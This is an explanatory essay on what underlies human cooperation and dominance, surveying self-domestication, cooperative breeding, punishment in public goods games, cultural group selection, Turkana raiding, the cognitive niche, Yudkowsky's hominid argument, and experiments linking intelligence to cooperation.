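The proposed link between temperament and facial bones is the neural crest, a group of cells in the embryo. These cells develop into pigment cells, facial bones and parts of the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. If selection for tameness weakened the development of neural crest cells, calmer animals would also tend to have white patches and shorter faces. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2021), in *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained*, defend this idea against Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell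 hypothesis*. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* summarises the main criticisms, which are that many of the traits seem unrelated to the neural crest and that there is little direct evidence that the same genes affect both behaviour and anatomy.

Supporters most often cite the human gene BAZ1B, which influences neural crest cells. People with Williams-Beuren syndrome lack one copy of it. They typically have distinctive, delicate faces and are very friendly to strangers, which *Molecules, Mechanisms, and Disorders of Self-Domestication* interprets as "hyperdomestication". Wrangham also cites evidence that *Homo sapiens* has genetic variants associated with self-domestication that Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group, lacked. But people with the syndrome are also missing about two dozen other genes, any of which might contribute to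 their friendliness. And even if one gene affects both face and temperament, we wouldn't know which of the two selection favoured.

### Infants with several carers

The anthropologists Kristen Hawkes and Sarah Hrdy start much earlier, about 2 million years ago, near the beginning of the genus *Homo*. They also start with infants instead of adult males. Among other apes, mothers provide almost all the care. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera report that in humans, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of it after early infancy. A mother with this help can have her next baby sooner, so her children have to compete for attention.

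A young chimpanzee is in almost constant contact with its mother and rarely has to persuade anyone to look after it. A human infant whose mother has gone to dig for roots depends on relatives such as a grandmother or aunt. It must keep them interested, notice when they are losing patience and compete with cousins for their care. Infants who read adults well and win them over get more food and protection. On this view, selection over many generations would favour skill at sharing feelings and attention.

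Some features of infancy fit this account. By about six weeks, babies smile at people from a distance, which chimpanzee infants don't do with other chimpanzees. From around their first birthday, children point dozens of times a day, often only to share their interest in something. Pointing begins at about the same age in every culture studied, which suggests an inherited tendency. Infants also engage in joint attention more readily with adults than with other infants. This is weaker evidence, because adults are better at keeping an exchange going and infants might prefer them whether or not this account is right.

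Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik argue that shared childcare also favours proactive prosociality in the helpers, which means helping others without being asked, with little or no loss to oneself. Their main example is marmosets, small South American monkeys that breed cooperatively. An adult marmoset with food will often call the young and wait for them to take it. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that captive groups may share up to 80% of the food they obtain in tests.

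In 2014 Burkart and colleagues compared 15 primate species, including humans, using a group service test, in which one individual can work an apparatus that brings food within reach of the others but gets none itself. The amount of care from individuals other than the mother predicted a species' helpfulness better than any other factor they considered. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* calls the study the most convincing evidence so far for the childcare account. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, describes helpfulness and tolerance as highest in humans and in the marmoset and tamarin family.

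The fifteen species are not independent cases, however, because every cooperative breeder in the sample apart from humans belonged to the marmoset family. Shared childcare and helpfulness may therefore have evolved together only twice, and another trait shared by marmosets and tamarins could account for much of the pattern. The wider evidence is mixed. According to *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, researchers have found prosocial behaviour in azure-winged magpies but not in meerkats, although both breed cooperatively. Among 49 marmosets, Burkart found that groups with more female helpers were less helpful and less tolerant.

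Wrangham adds that wolves also breed cooperatively, yet male wolves are often aggressive toward each other. He also thinks a change that began 2 million years ago can't explain features found only in *Homo sapiens*. This objection assumes that lower aggression is unique to our species, a claim that rests on the disputed evidence from skulls and genes.

### Why marmosets don't dominate

Cooperative breeding alone does not seem to be enough to produce human cooperation. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* estimates that it occurs in 15 to 25% of bird species and 2.5 to 3% of mammals. If it were enough, some of these animals should have developed something similar to human cooperation. Marmosets, which breed cooperatively, are more helpful than chimpanzees but have no more power over the world.

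Defenders reply that humans evolved the new temperament when they already had the mind of an ape. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera explain joint attention in infants as a combination of a human pleasure in sharing emotions and an ape's understanding of goals. On this account, marmosets have the motive to share emotions but don't understand goals well enough, and chimpanzees understand goals but lack the motive.

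This is a reasonable answer, but it makes ape cognition as necessary as temperament. It also rests on a single lineage, and bonobos are hard for it to explain. They have ape cognition, and Wrangham regards them as self-domesticated, yet *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that they failed to help in two kinds of test, one of them the group service test. Defenders can point out that bonobo mothers raise their young largely alone and that bonobos still fight far more than people do. But without an independent measure of how much tolerance is enough, almost any outcome could fit this answer.

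### What temperament predicts

The temperament view predicts that cooperation can improve even when individuals get no better at understanding others or making plans, which could not happen if cognition were all that mattered. An ape that knows how a task works should do better with a partner it tolerates than with one it fears, and experiments with chimpanzees and bonobos have tested this. The view also predicts that selection for temperament alone will improve social skills.

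The foxes partly support this second prediction. Belyaev's team selected only for tameness, but Undark's *The Fox in the Time Machine* (2019) reports that the tame foxes are especially good at problems that depend on social cognition. Hare and colleagues described this in 2005 as a by-product of domestication. Chance differences between small populations could undermine a comparison between two groups of farm foxes, but the foxes' Canadian origin doesn't. The tame foxes may do better simply because calm foxes pay more attention to people, while frightened ones look for a way out. That would still support the temperament view, since fear would have been hiding an ability the foxes already had. But cooperating with a human experimenter is different from working with another fox, and the experiment didn't produce foxes that hunt together.

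### Combining childcare and foraging

Tomasello and his colleagues initially accepted that shared childcare could have made humans less aggressive and more tolerant around food, but not that it produced shared intentionality. When Hawkes asked why infants would need skills that evolved for adult foraging, they answered that such skills take time to develop. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera now call that answer inadequate, because infants share attention many years before they forage with partners.

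They keep their other objection, that winning a grandmother's attention is too simple a problem to have led to conventions, norms and institutions. They resolve this by combining the two accounts. Mothers with help could forage more productively, and the helpers would share the food. Skills that first evolved to win over adults could then "migrate up" to later ages, where they would be useful for working with others. Demands on adults could also favour children who began to practise earlier, so that adult skills would "migrate down".

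Middle childhood connects the two. Children can defer to adults, who have authority over them and know more, but playmates of the same age have no such authority, so they have to work out together what to play and how to share. Children also begin to care about their reputations. Five-year-olds, unlike chimpanzees, adjust their behaviour to how others will judge their cooperation.

The combined account explains both why shared intentionality appears so early and why it became so complex, which neither theory did alone. But because the account allows skills to shift earlier or later in development, it is hard to think of an age of onset that would count against it, and Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera admit that finding empirical support is "not straightforward". It also relies on cultural norms to explain cooperation in large societies, since gentle, tolerant people can still leave shared work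 to others.

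## Norms, institutions and cooperation among strangers

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who study how culture evolves, think norms keep people from leaving shared work to others. In their view, people cooperate with strangers because they grow up in societies that expect it and punish those who refuse. Cultural group selection could spread the norms that made groups successful, so nobody had to design them. Bowles and Gintis add that life under such norms, together with war between groups, changed the motives people inherit.

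Biologists usually explain helping in two other ways. In kin selection, an animal that helps its relatives promotes the genes it shares with them. In reciprocity, helping benefits the helper because the recipient is likely to help in return. Reciprocity works well between two individuals but less well in groups, as Sigmund explains in *Punish or perish?* (2007). A group member who stops contributing to get back at a cheat also hurts those who cooperate.

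Kinship doesn't seem to explain cooperation even within bands. In *Co-Residence Patterns in Hunter-Gatherer Societies Show Unique Human Social Structure*, Hill, Walker and colleagues (2011) analysed who lived with whom among 5,067 people in 32 present-day foraging societies. The average person lived in a band of about 28 adults, of whom generally fewer than three, or less than 10%, were close relatives. Both men and women could stay in the band they were born into or leave it, so people came to know many unrelated adults elsewhere. But members of a band know each other well, so reciprocity and reputation might still explain much of their cooperation. Present-day foragers may also live differently from those of the distant past.

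In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised the related view that humans rule the world because only they can cooperate flexibly in large numbers. Ants cooperate in large numbers but rigidly, while chimpanzees cooperate flexibly but only with a few others they know well. Harari thinks that shared fictions, such as gods, nations, money and companies, hold large human groups together. Two people who have never met can work for the same company because both believe it exists and will pay them.

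Strangers need shared expectations to cooperate, as Harari argues, but shared belief alone doesn't solve the free-rider problem. A tax evader may believe in his country as firmly as his neighbours do, and a counterfeiter relies on other people's belief in money.

### The public goods game

Economists study free riding in the laboratory with the public goods game. In the version that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, four players received 20 money units each and decided how many to put into a common pool. For every unit in the pool, each of the four got 0.4 units back. A unit was therefore worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it. A player who gives *g* when the whole group gives *G* ends the round with

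20 − *g* + 0.4*G*.

If all four give everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32 units. If one keeps his 20 while the others give all of theirs, he ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and they end with 24. If nobody gives anything, they all stay at 20.

In some rounds, players could then see what the others had given and pay to punish them. In Macmillan's textbook figure on the experiment, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, each unit a player spends takes three away from the player being punished. A lone free rider gains 12 units by keeping his money, so the others have to spend more than 4 units in total to make free riding unprofitable.

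| What the players do | Free rider | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | – | 32 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 |
| Three give, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 |
| Three give and each spends 2 on punishment | 26 | 22 |

The free rider still finishes ahead of the people who punished him, but he would have had 32 if he had contributed, so he has a reason to contribute next time.

Punishers in Fehr and Gächter's experiment had no selfish reason to punish. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same player twice, and only other people would benefit if a free rider started contributing. Purely selfish players would never punish. Expecting no punishment, they would also contribute nothing, just as they would without the option to punish.

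Punishment changed contributions a great deal. Sigmund reports that players at first gave slightly more than half of their money without punishment and close to 60% with it. Over six rounds, contributions declined without punishment and rose quickly with it, to almost 100% in his summary. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports an earlier experiment in which players punished free riders more heavily the further they fell below the group's standard.

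However, average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, because the fee and the fine both destroy money. In the example, punishment reduces the group's total from 116 units to 92. Sigmund expects punishment to pay for itself only later, once nearly everybody contributes and the threat is enough.

Fehr and Fischbacher, in *The nature of human altruism* (2003), explain why contributions decline without punishment. Many people are willing to give if others do, but on average they give somewhat less than they expect from the rest. Players who expect the others to contribute 80% may give 50% themselves. When they see that the average was only 50%, they lower their expectations and give about 30%. Cooperation can therefore collapse even when most people would prefer to cooperate, because a few who never give anything are enough to lower expectations. Letting players punish free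 riders directly can reverse the decline, and in theory even a minority willing to punish can make a selfish majority cooperate.

Fehr and Fischbacher call this willingness "strong reciprocity". Strong reciprocators reward people who cooperate and punish people who don't, even when they gain nothing from it. In another experiment, one player had 100 units to share with a second player who had none. A third player, with 50 units of his own, watched and could pay to punish the first. 55% of these bystanders punished transfers of less than half. Such punishment matters for large societies because a norm is much stronger if people enforce it on behalf of others.

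One objection is that people evolved among acquaintances and simply bring the same habits into an anonymous laboratory, as the evolutionary biologist Stuart West and his colleagues have broadly argued. Reputation does matter, but players clearly understood when it was at stake. In one experiment that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, donors helped in 74% of cases when they could gain a reputation by it, and in 37% when they could not. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a split of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. When future partners would learn about refusals, 82% of those receiving offers held out for more.

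These results show that people adjust their behaviour when others are watching, but they don't rule out that the remaining generosity is a habit from life among acquaintances. People may also punish for reasons other than fairness. *Punishment*, a review of its uses, cites a proposal that people reject low offers to avoid being put in a subordinate position. The review also suggests that someone who suspects a rival of punishing him to get ahead may retaliate instead of cooperating.

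### Who punishes the people who don't punish?

If two of the three contributors in the example each spend 3 units on punishing the free rider and the third spends nothing, the free rider still loses 18 units. The two punishers end with 21 units each, while the third contributor keeps 24. She is a second-order free rider, someone who contributes but leaves the punishment to others.

Sigmund describes how punishing free riders changes a population over time. When nearly everyone punishes, free riders do badly and disappear. People who contribute without punishing then do just as well as the punishers, since there is nobody to punish, and their numbers can grow by chance. Whenever a few free riders turn up, these people do better than the punishers because they avoid the losses that come with punishing. Eventually too few punishers are left to stop the free riders, who take over. A few punishers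 would also have trouble spreading in a population of free riders, because they would have to punish almost everyone, at great loss to themselves and with little effect on each free rider.

Punishing people who fail to punish free riders leads to a regress, because someone must then punish those who fail to punish them, and so on. Henrich and Boyd proposed a way out in 2001. Punishers lose less when fewer people break the rules. If a punisher loses 2 units by punishing a free rider, but one turns up only once in a hundred rounds, the punisher loses an average of 0.02 units per round compared with someone who never punishes. The difference is smaller still at the next level, where people punish those who fail to punish. A weak tendency to copy the majority could then be enough to keep punishment common. However, Sigmund points out that the same tendency works against punishment when it is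 rare.

Under other proposals, cooperation can start more easily. In a model by James Fowler, people can stay out of the joint project. When free riders take over, the project becomes unattractive and most people leave, and the small groups of cooperators that form afterwards can do well again. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles modelled punishers who act only when enough others are willing to join in, which reduces the burden on each of them.

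Punishing free riders may also bring the punisher a net benefit. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, simulated populations in which punishers could leave some free riders unpunished, punished free riders could start contributing, and individuals belonged to several overlapping groups. Under these conditions, punishment evolved because it benefited the individuals who did it. This is plausible for a band or a village, where a punisher will work with the reformed free rider again, but less so for a city, where he probably won't.

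Large societies mostly assign the punishment of free riders to specific people. Ten households that need a ditch can pay a watchman to fine anyone who doesn't show up to dig and anyone who doesn't contribute to his pay. Nobody then has to confront a neighbour. In experiments that Mathew (2017) cites in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, groups dealt with second-order free riders, who don't contribute to enforcement, more reliably when members paid for a central punisher than when they punished each other.

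But people will pay a watchman's fines only if he has authority. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found a possible first step. When one member of a group could punish at lower cost than the rest, the others tacitly left it to him, and he often did it even at a loss. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* describes several steps between a strong man who settles disputes and a court. Third parties may first punish offenders without any organisation, then organise, make the penalties common knowledge, and finally pool resources to pay for enforcement, as taxpayers do for a police force.

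### How cultural group selection works

Punishment explains how a norm can persist, but it can make almost any norm persist. Boyd and Richerson made this point in 1992. If villagers beat anyone who works on a holy day, people will rest on holy days, whether or not the village benefits. A theory of punishment therefore doesn't explain why so many norms seem to serve the group. Cultural group selection is meant to fill this gap, in the following steps:

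1. Groups come to have different norms, by accident or by experiment. One village fines people who miss the ditch digging, and its neighbour doesn't.
2. The differences last, because newcomers and children adopt the local norm and people punish those who break it.
3. Some norms bring their groups more food, more allies or more victories. The village that fines absentees has water in a dry year.
4. These norms spread. The successful village may conquer its neighbour, take in people who leave it, or serve as a model for it.
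5. As this repeats, norms that support cooperation become common over a wider area, and groups can grow.

People can benefit from a norm without understanding why it helps them. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) gives the example of traditional recipes in the Americas that add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency. When researchers asked about the ash, the cooks called it a custom and said it wasn't necessary. A rule about sharing meat could likewise preserve peace in a village whose members think they are pleasing a spirit.

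Many biologists doubt that selection between groups has much effect on genes, because groups that exchange members soon become genetically similar. Groups can stay culturally different even when they exchange members. The usual measure of difference between groups is FST, the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of variants and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within each group is the same.

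If 90% of people in one group carry a certain gene and 10% do in another group of equal size, FST is 0.64. If one person in ten then moves to the other group each generation, the difference in the gene's frequency shrinks by a fifth each time. After ten generations, 54% carry the gene in one group and 46% in the other, and FST is below 0.01. But if the 90% and 10% are instead the shares of people who follow a norm, and migrants adopt norms in the proportions found in their new group, the groups remain as different as they were.

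This has a large effect on what selection can do. Let *c* be how much worse a person with the trait does than others in the same group, and *b* how much better, per head, a group does if everyone has the trait than if nobody does. The trait spreads overall if

*b*/*c* > (1 − FST)/FST.

With an FST of 0.64, the benefit only has to be slightly more than half the cost. With the gene's FST after ten generations, it must be more than 130 times the cost. Punishment also lowers *c*, and may make it negative, because people who break the norm lose more than they save. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the theory, therefore treats this kind of group selection as consistent with self-interest. Individuals follow the norm out of self-interest, and competition between groups affects which norm it is in their interest to follow.

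The theory predicts that people will cooperate most readily with groups whose norms resemble their own. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* found this pattern among pastoral groups. It compared norms about cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life and cultural markers such as dress. When each kind was considered separately, only similarity in raiding norms and in cultural markers predicted cooperation, and the effect of raiding norms was about three times as large on the study's scale. One would expect this if war drove much of the selection between groups. But cooperation may also make norms more similar, because groups that already cooperate have more occasion to adopt each other's norms, and allies who raid together need the same rules for raiding.

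Steven Pinker's 2012 essay *The False Allure of Group Selection* rejects the whole approach. Pinker argues that groups don't reproduce as organisms do. An empire that conquers its neighbours grows, but it doesn't leave offspring that inherit its traits with random mutations. In his view, calling its success "selection" adds nothing to an ordinary historical account, and individuals in successful groups often cooperate because they benefit or because someone forces them to. West and his colleagues add that, for genes, group selection and kin selection are two ways of doing the same calculation. If so, group selection can't explain the evolution of any self-sacrifice that kin selection rules out.

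West's argument is strong against the idea that humans evolved genes for sacrificing themselves for strangers, but weaker against cultural group selection, which requires only lasting differences in norms between groups and a tendency for successful groups' norms to spread. Pinker's objection is harder to dismiss. It makes sense to speak of selection between groups when one village conquers another and imposes its rules, but when villagers choose to copy a prosperous neighbour's fines, their own judgement explains much of the change. Defenders of the theory count both cases as group selection, which makes the theory broader but also harder to test against explanations based on individual choice.

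### Fairness in fifteen societies

If norms for dealing with strangers evolved culturally, people should treat strangers more fairly in societies where they deal with them more often. Henrich and colleagues tested this in a 2010 paper in *Science*. They had people from 15 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage earners, play three games for money. The simplest was the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with an anonymous partner who has no say. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, gave away about a quarter on average, while people in rural Missouri gave nearly half.

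Henrich and colleagues measured each population's involvement in markets by the share of its calories that people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. People offered more where this share was higher. Followers of a world religion such as Christianity or Islam also offered more in some of the three games. In the dictator game, offers were roughly 20 percentage points higher for a society that buys all its food and has a world religion than for one that buys no food and has a local religion. People in larger communities were more willing to punish unfair offers, as one would expect if gossip is enough to enforce fairness in small communities but not in large ones.

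This is good evidence against the idea that people everywhere have the same inborn sense of how to treat strangers. It doesn't establish that markets make people fair, because fair-minded people may find it easier to trade, and people who often handle money with strangers may treat an experiment as a market transaction and apply market norms. The finding on religion also leaves open whether belief in punishing gods came before or after large societies, a question that historical databases are better suited to answer. The Hadza share food widely in daily life, so their low offers to an anonymous partner don't mean that they are selfish.

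### Raiding with strangers

The Turkana, cattle herders in northern Kenya with no central government, provide one of the best-documented cases of risky cooperation among people who barely know each other. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids on neighbouring peoples. The large raiding parties averaged 315 men from many settlements, most of whom were neither related nor in day-to-day contact. On average, a warrior had a 1% chance of dying in such a raid.

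Some Turkana men deserted on the way to raids or hung back when the fighting started, and the community sometimes beat or fined them. Mathew and Boyd found that Turkana norms of war favoured the whole ethnic group, then about half a million people, over smaller groupings within it. They conclude that cooperation on this scale, with punishment by third parties, could have deep roots in human evolution and doesn't require a state.

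Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, doubted that people in small societies punish one another as Fehr and Gächter's subjects did in the laboratory. In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), he argued that the experiments show people are willing to punish at their own expense, but that field studies seldom find individuals doing so. People in small societies usually gossip about offenders, ridicule them or avoid them, which requires little sacrifice. When they use force, they tend to agree on it first and act together.

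The Turkana evidence supports Guala on how people punish but also shows that punishment can be severe. Mathew presented Turkana adults with stories about a warrior who saw another behave like a coward. They disapproved of the warrior if he let the coward off, but even more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They were also more likely to call a punishment wrong if he had acted without consulting anyone, as punishers in laboratory experiments do. Legitimate punishment comes from the coward's age mates, who decide on it collectively. They are men born within a few years of him who herd, raid and attend gatherings together.

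These judgements could solve the second-order problem, since a man who refuses to join in a deserved punishment risks his reputation. But people risk nothing by disapproving of a character in a story, and Mathew found no reported case in which anyone directly punished a real second-order free rider. She suggests that such cases may be rare or hard to detect, or that milder consequences are enough. Defenders of the theory can similarly argue that an effective threat of punishment seldom has to be carried out. A low count of punishments therefore doesn't show whether punishment is important, and only a comparison with similar groups that lack the threat could settle the matter.

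Self-interest may explain more of the raiding than Mathew and Boyd allow. The average participant in a large raid gained 11 cows, compared with three in a small, stealthy one, and successful raiders gain status. A man who runs away endangers those beside him, so his age mates protect themselves by punishing him. Self-interest explains well why men join raids and punish cowards, but less well why the norms would favour the whole group of half a million people over a warrior's own section of it, unless the sections need each other's help too often to fight each other.

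The anthropologist Manvir Singh extends this reasoning to rules in general. In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules* (2017), written with Wrangham and Luke Glowacki, he argues that people propose and support rules that benefit themselves. The rules serve the group when interests coincide, as with the households that all need water, but they serve a few people when those few have most of the power. This would explain why many societies have had norms that supported slavery or reserved land for a ruling family.

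Supporters of cultural group selection can accept that norms begin this way. Competition between groups could still remove the most harmful ones, since a village whose chief takes all the water will lose people to its neighbours. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to find out whether rules that enrich the powerful at the group's expense are rarer where groups compete more fiercely. If Singh is right, cooperation among strangers depends partly on individual reasoning, because people who make rules need to foresee whom each rule will benefit and persuade others to accept it.

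## Individual intelligence as the source of human cooperation

People who trace human dominance to individual intelligence see cooperation among strangers as something clever animals invent, like bows and ploughs. If ten households need a ditch, they can fine anyone who doesn't turn up to dig, but first somebody has to think of the fine and persuade the others. Contracts, courts and money can be explained the same way. On this view, attributing human power to cooperation still attributes it to intelligence, because intelligence produced the cooperation.

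Those who hold this view can accept most of the evidence about norms and institutions. They disagree with supporters of cultural group selection mainly about how much foresight goes into making norms. If groups find good norms by accident and keep them without knowing why they work, as the cooks who added ash to maize did, nobody has to be clever. But if people mostly design their rules, better reasoning should lead to better cooperation.

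### The cognitive niche

Pinker (2010) argues in *The cognitive niche* that human intelligence is an adaptation to a way of life that depends on knowledge and on other people. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the term "cognitive niche" in 1987. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Most predators overcome these defences by evolving over many generations. People can think of a trap, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, within one lifetime, and the animal or plant can't evolve fast enough to respond.

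Pinker illustrates this with the way the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. They light crusts from old termite nests at the entrance, because these burn slowly and give off thick smoke, and seal the other holes where smoke comes out. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear movement. Once, after they had dug several holes and found nothing, a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo.

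Some of this knowledge came from earlier generations, and the man with the vine improvised the rest. The hunt also needed several people who could talk to each other. Pinker thinks that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each makes the other two more valuable.

Language makes a skill more valuable because its owner can teach it to others with little effort and without losing it. Sharing knowledge can therefore be worthwhile even when a favour in return is unlikely. If a fish is worth 1 to the giver and 2 to a hungrier neighbour, giving it away is worthwhile only if the chance of getting a favour worth 2 in return is above 50%. If a tip about where to fish takes effort worth 0.05 and brings the neighbour 5, a chance of just over 1% of getting a favour worth 5 is enough. Cooperation in turn makes language worth having, since there is little point in informing an enemy.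 Reciprocity also requires intelligence, because people have to recognise individuals, remember what they did, judge whether it was cheating, and find out through gossip whom to trust.

Pinker suggests that our ancestors were the ones to enter this niche because they already had useful traits such as grasping hands, upright walking, some meat in their diet and life in groups. He proposes testing the theory by checking whether genes that particularly affect intelligence, language or social behaviour show signs of selection in the human lineage. Such signs would count against the idea that a single mutation made us human, but they wouldn't help decide between Pinker's theory and Tomasello's, since Tomasello would also expect selection on these three abilities.

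Pinker's theory supports the intelligence view less than it first appears to, because it gives priority to neither intelligence nor cooperation. If each ability raised the value of the others, intelligence made cooperation possible, but cooperation also made intelligence worth the energy it used.

Pinker's remarks on modern institutions give the view more support. He concedes that the rules of these institutions don't come naturally, and that people left to themselves bring the habits of small societies into large organisations, which leads to nepotism, cronyism and deference to authority. A university works only if its members learn to treat ideas as common property and to separate rank from being right, so that a department head can demand a larger office but can't demand that others agree. Pinker thinks people manage this by analogy, applying ways of thinking that evolved for one purpose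 to another. If he is right, evolved social instincts can't explain large institutions and often get in their way. Human reasoning has to explain what instincts can't, although people may apply it gradually over many generations, with each reformer correcting only the latest abuse.

### Yudkowsky's hominid argument

Yudkowsky uses the human case to argue about how much power a small change in the brain can bring. In *Surprised by Brains* (2008), part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance, he imagines two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen intelligence. They disagree about the first hominids. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominids' genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The other replies that the returns to a more complex brain may be discontinuous, just as one missing gear can keep a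 flying machine on the ground.

In a follow-up essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggests how this could have happened without evolution speeding up. Each improvement made the next more likely, so our ancestors "fell up the stairs", while chimpanzees never took the first step. His guess at the steps, which he calls unoriginal, is that modelling other individuals improved hominids' models of themselves, which supported recursive thinking, which enabled language. Language then led to politics, which led to selection for outwitting others.

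The cascade explains how two similar genomes can lead to such different outcomes. But nearly every step in it is social and would have done little for a hominid with nobody to model, talk to or outwit, so Tomasello could accept much of it. Hanson's reply also depended on what individuals can pass to each other. He noted that improvements to the brain could not spread from early humans to chimpanzees, whereas human inventions spread by imitation.

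In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that adding more minds increases thinking power least, making minds larger or faster increases it more, and designing them better increases it most. His main example is that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He thinks the difference lies mostly in how the brain processes information and only partly in its size. He argues that if making an *Australopithecus* brain four times larger had been enough, evolution would have produced human intelligence much sooner.

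That inference is doubtful, because large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, as Pinker notes, so they may have grown slowly even if greater size was all that mattered. Human and ape cortex are also similar, which is some reason to think size mattered a good deal, though similar tissue can be wired differently.

Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of hominid brains. Selection should stop enlarging the brain once an extra gram uses more energy than it brings in. Hominid brains grew for about 2 million years, which Yudkowsky's summary of the paper treats as evidence that the benefit of extra brain was rising, presumably because the wiring was improving. But an extra gram would also have become more useful if there was more to learn from other people, even with no change in wiring. Better food could also have kept brains growing by making energy easier to get.

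The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar weakness, because the human in it has language and an education and the chimpanzees have neither. It therefore doesn't show how much of the human's ability came from the brain alone. It does show convincingly that greater numbers can't replace every ability, since a million animals that can't follow a proof won't produce one together.

### Cooperation among people with different test scores

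Experimental evidence indicates that reasoning ability helps people cooperate. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) compares how groups sorted by intelligence played the same games. The 2017 working-paper version describes 792 participants across all treatments, recruited from students at the University of Warwick. On the first day they took tests, including Raven's matrices, which measure reasoning with visual patterns. Two days later, they returned to play for money in sessions made up of either higher or lower scorers. Nobody told them how the sessions had been formed, and hardly anyone guessed.

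The most important game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 48 units, and if both defected, each got 25. A player who defected while the other cooperated got 50 and left the other with 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Everyone then moved on to a new partner, and play continued this way for about 45 minutes in total.

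A player who defected on a cooperative partner gained only 2 units. If the partner then defected for the rest of the match, the player would get 25 units instead of 48 in each later round. With an average of three more rounds, the expected loss was 69 units. A player who thinks ahead should therefore keep cooperating with a partner who will retaliate.

Higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five matches. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the others. Proto and colleagues traced much of the difference to what players did after a round in which both had cooperated. Lower scorers were more likely to defect then, taking the 2 units and losing the partner's cooperation. The researchers compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Higher scorers were also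 at least as strict as lower scorers with partners who defected.

The other games help rule out the simpler explanation that clever people are nicer. In the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, a player who breaks an established agreement loses immediately. In the battle of the sexes, the players prefer different outcomes but both get nothing unless they settle on the same one, so the fair solution is to take turns. A variant adds a compromise that is good for both players, but either can gain briefly by deviating from it.

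| Game | Immediate gain from breaking an agreement | Higher-scoring groups compared with lower-scoring groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of another round | Yes | Much more cooperation |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | Yes | More compromise |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 50% chance of another round | Yes | Little difference, apart from one session |
| Stag hunt | No | No significant difference |
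| Battle of the sexes | No | Slightly faster to agree, then no difference |

When the chance of another round was only 50%, higher scorers mostly stopped cooperating as well. They may have done so because cooperating was riskier in these shorter matches. For a player choosing between always defecting and cooperating until the partner defects, cooperating is the better choice in longer matches if the player is more than about 16% confident that the partner will do the same. In the shorter matches, the player needs to be about 38% confident. Higher scorers responded to this difference, so they weren't cooperating regardless of the consequences.

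Proto and colleagues also sorted people by personality. Agreeableness and conscientiousness affected cooperation, but their effects faded while the effect of intelligence grew. This fits poorly with a theory based only on temperament, although university students already have far more self-control and tolerance than the apes in that theory. The stag hunt result fits the intelligence view even less well. Tomasello and his colleagues use that game as their model of early human foraging, and higher intelligence scores made no lasting difference in it.

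Cooperation was about 14% lower in the lower-scoring sessions than in sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers, but the higher-scoring sessions did not differ significantly from the mixed ones. A population may therefore need only some people who reason well about consequences, if the rest learn from them. However, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, a follow-up by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted partners of lower ability less.

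These experiments are good evidence that reasoning helps pairs sustain cooperation when tempted to defect, but much weaker evidence that intelligence created cooperation among strangers. The researchers supplied the rules and guaranteed the payments, and every player had grown up among people who keep agreements. The gap in intelligence between two groups of students is also tiny compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

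### Ant colonies

Social insects are the clearest case of large-scale cooperation without flexible minds. A mature colony of leafcutter ants can have several million workers. Some cut leaves and others carry them, while smaller workers tend the fungus that grows on the chewed leaves and feeds the colony. The ancestors of leafcutters farmed fungus tens of millions of years before people planted wheat. By most estimates, all the world's ants together weigh more than all wild birds and mammals combined.

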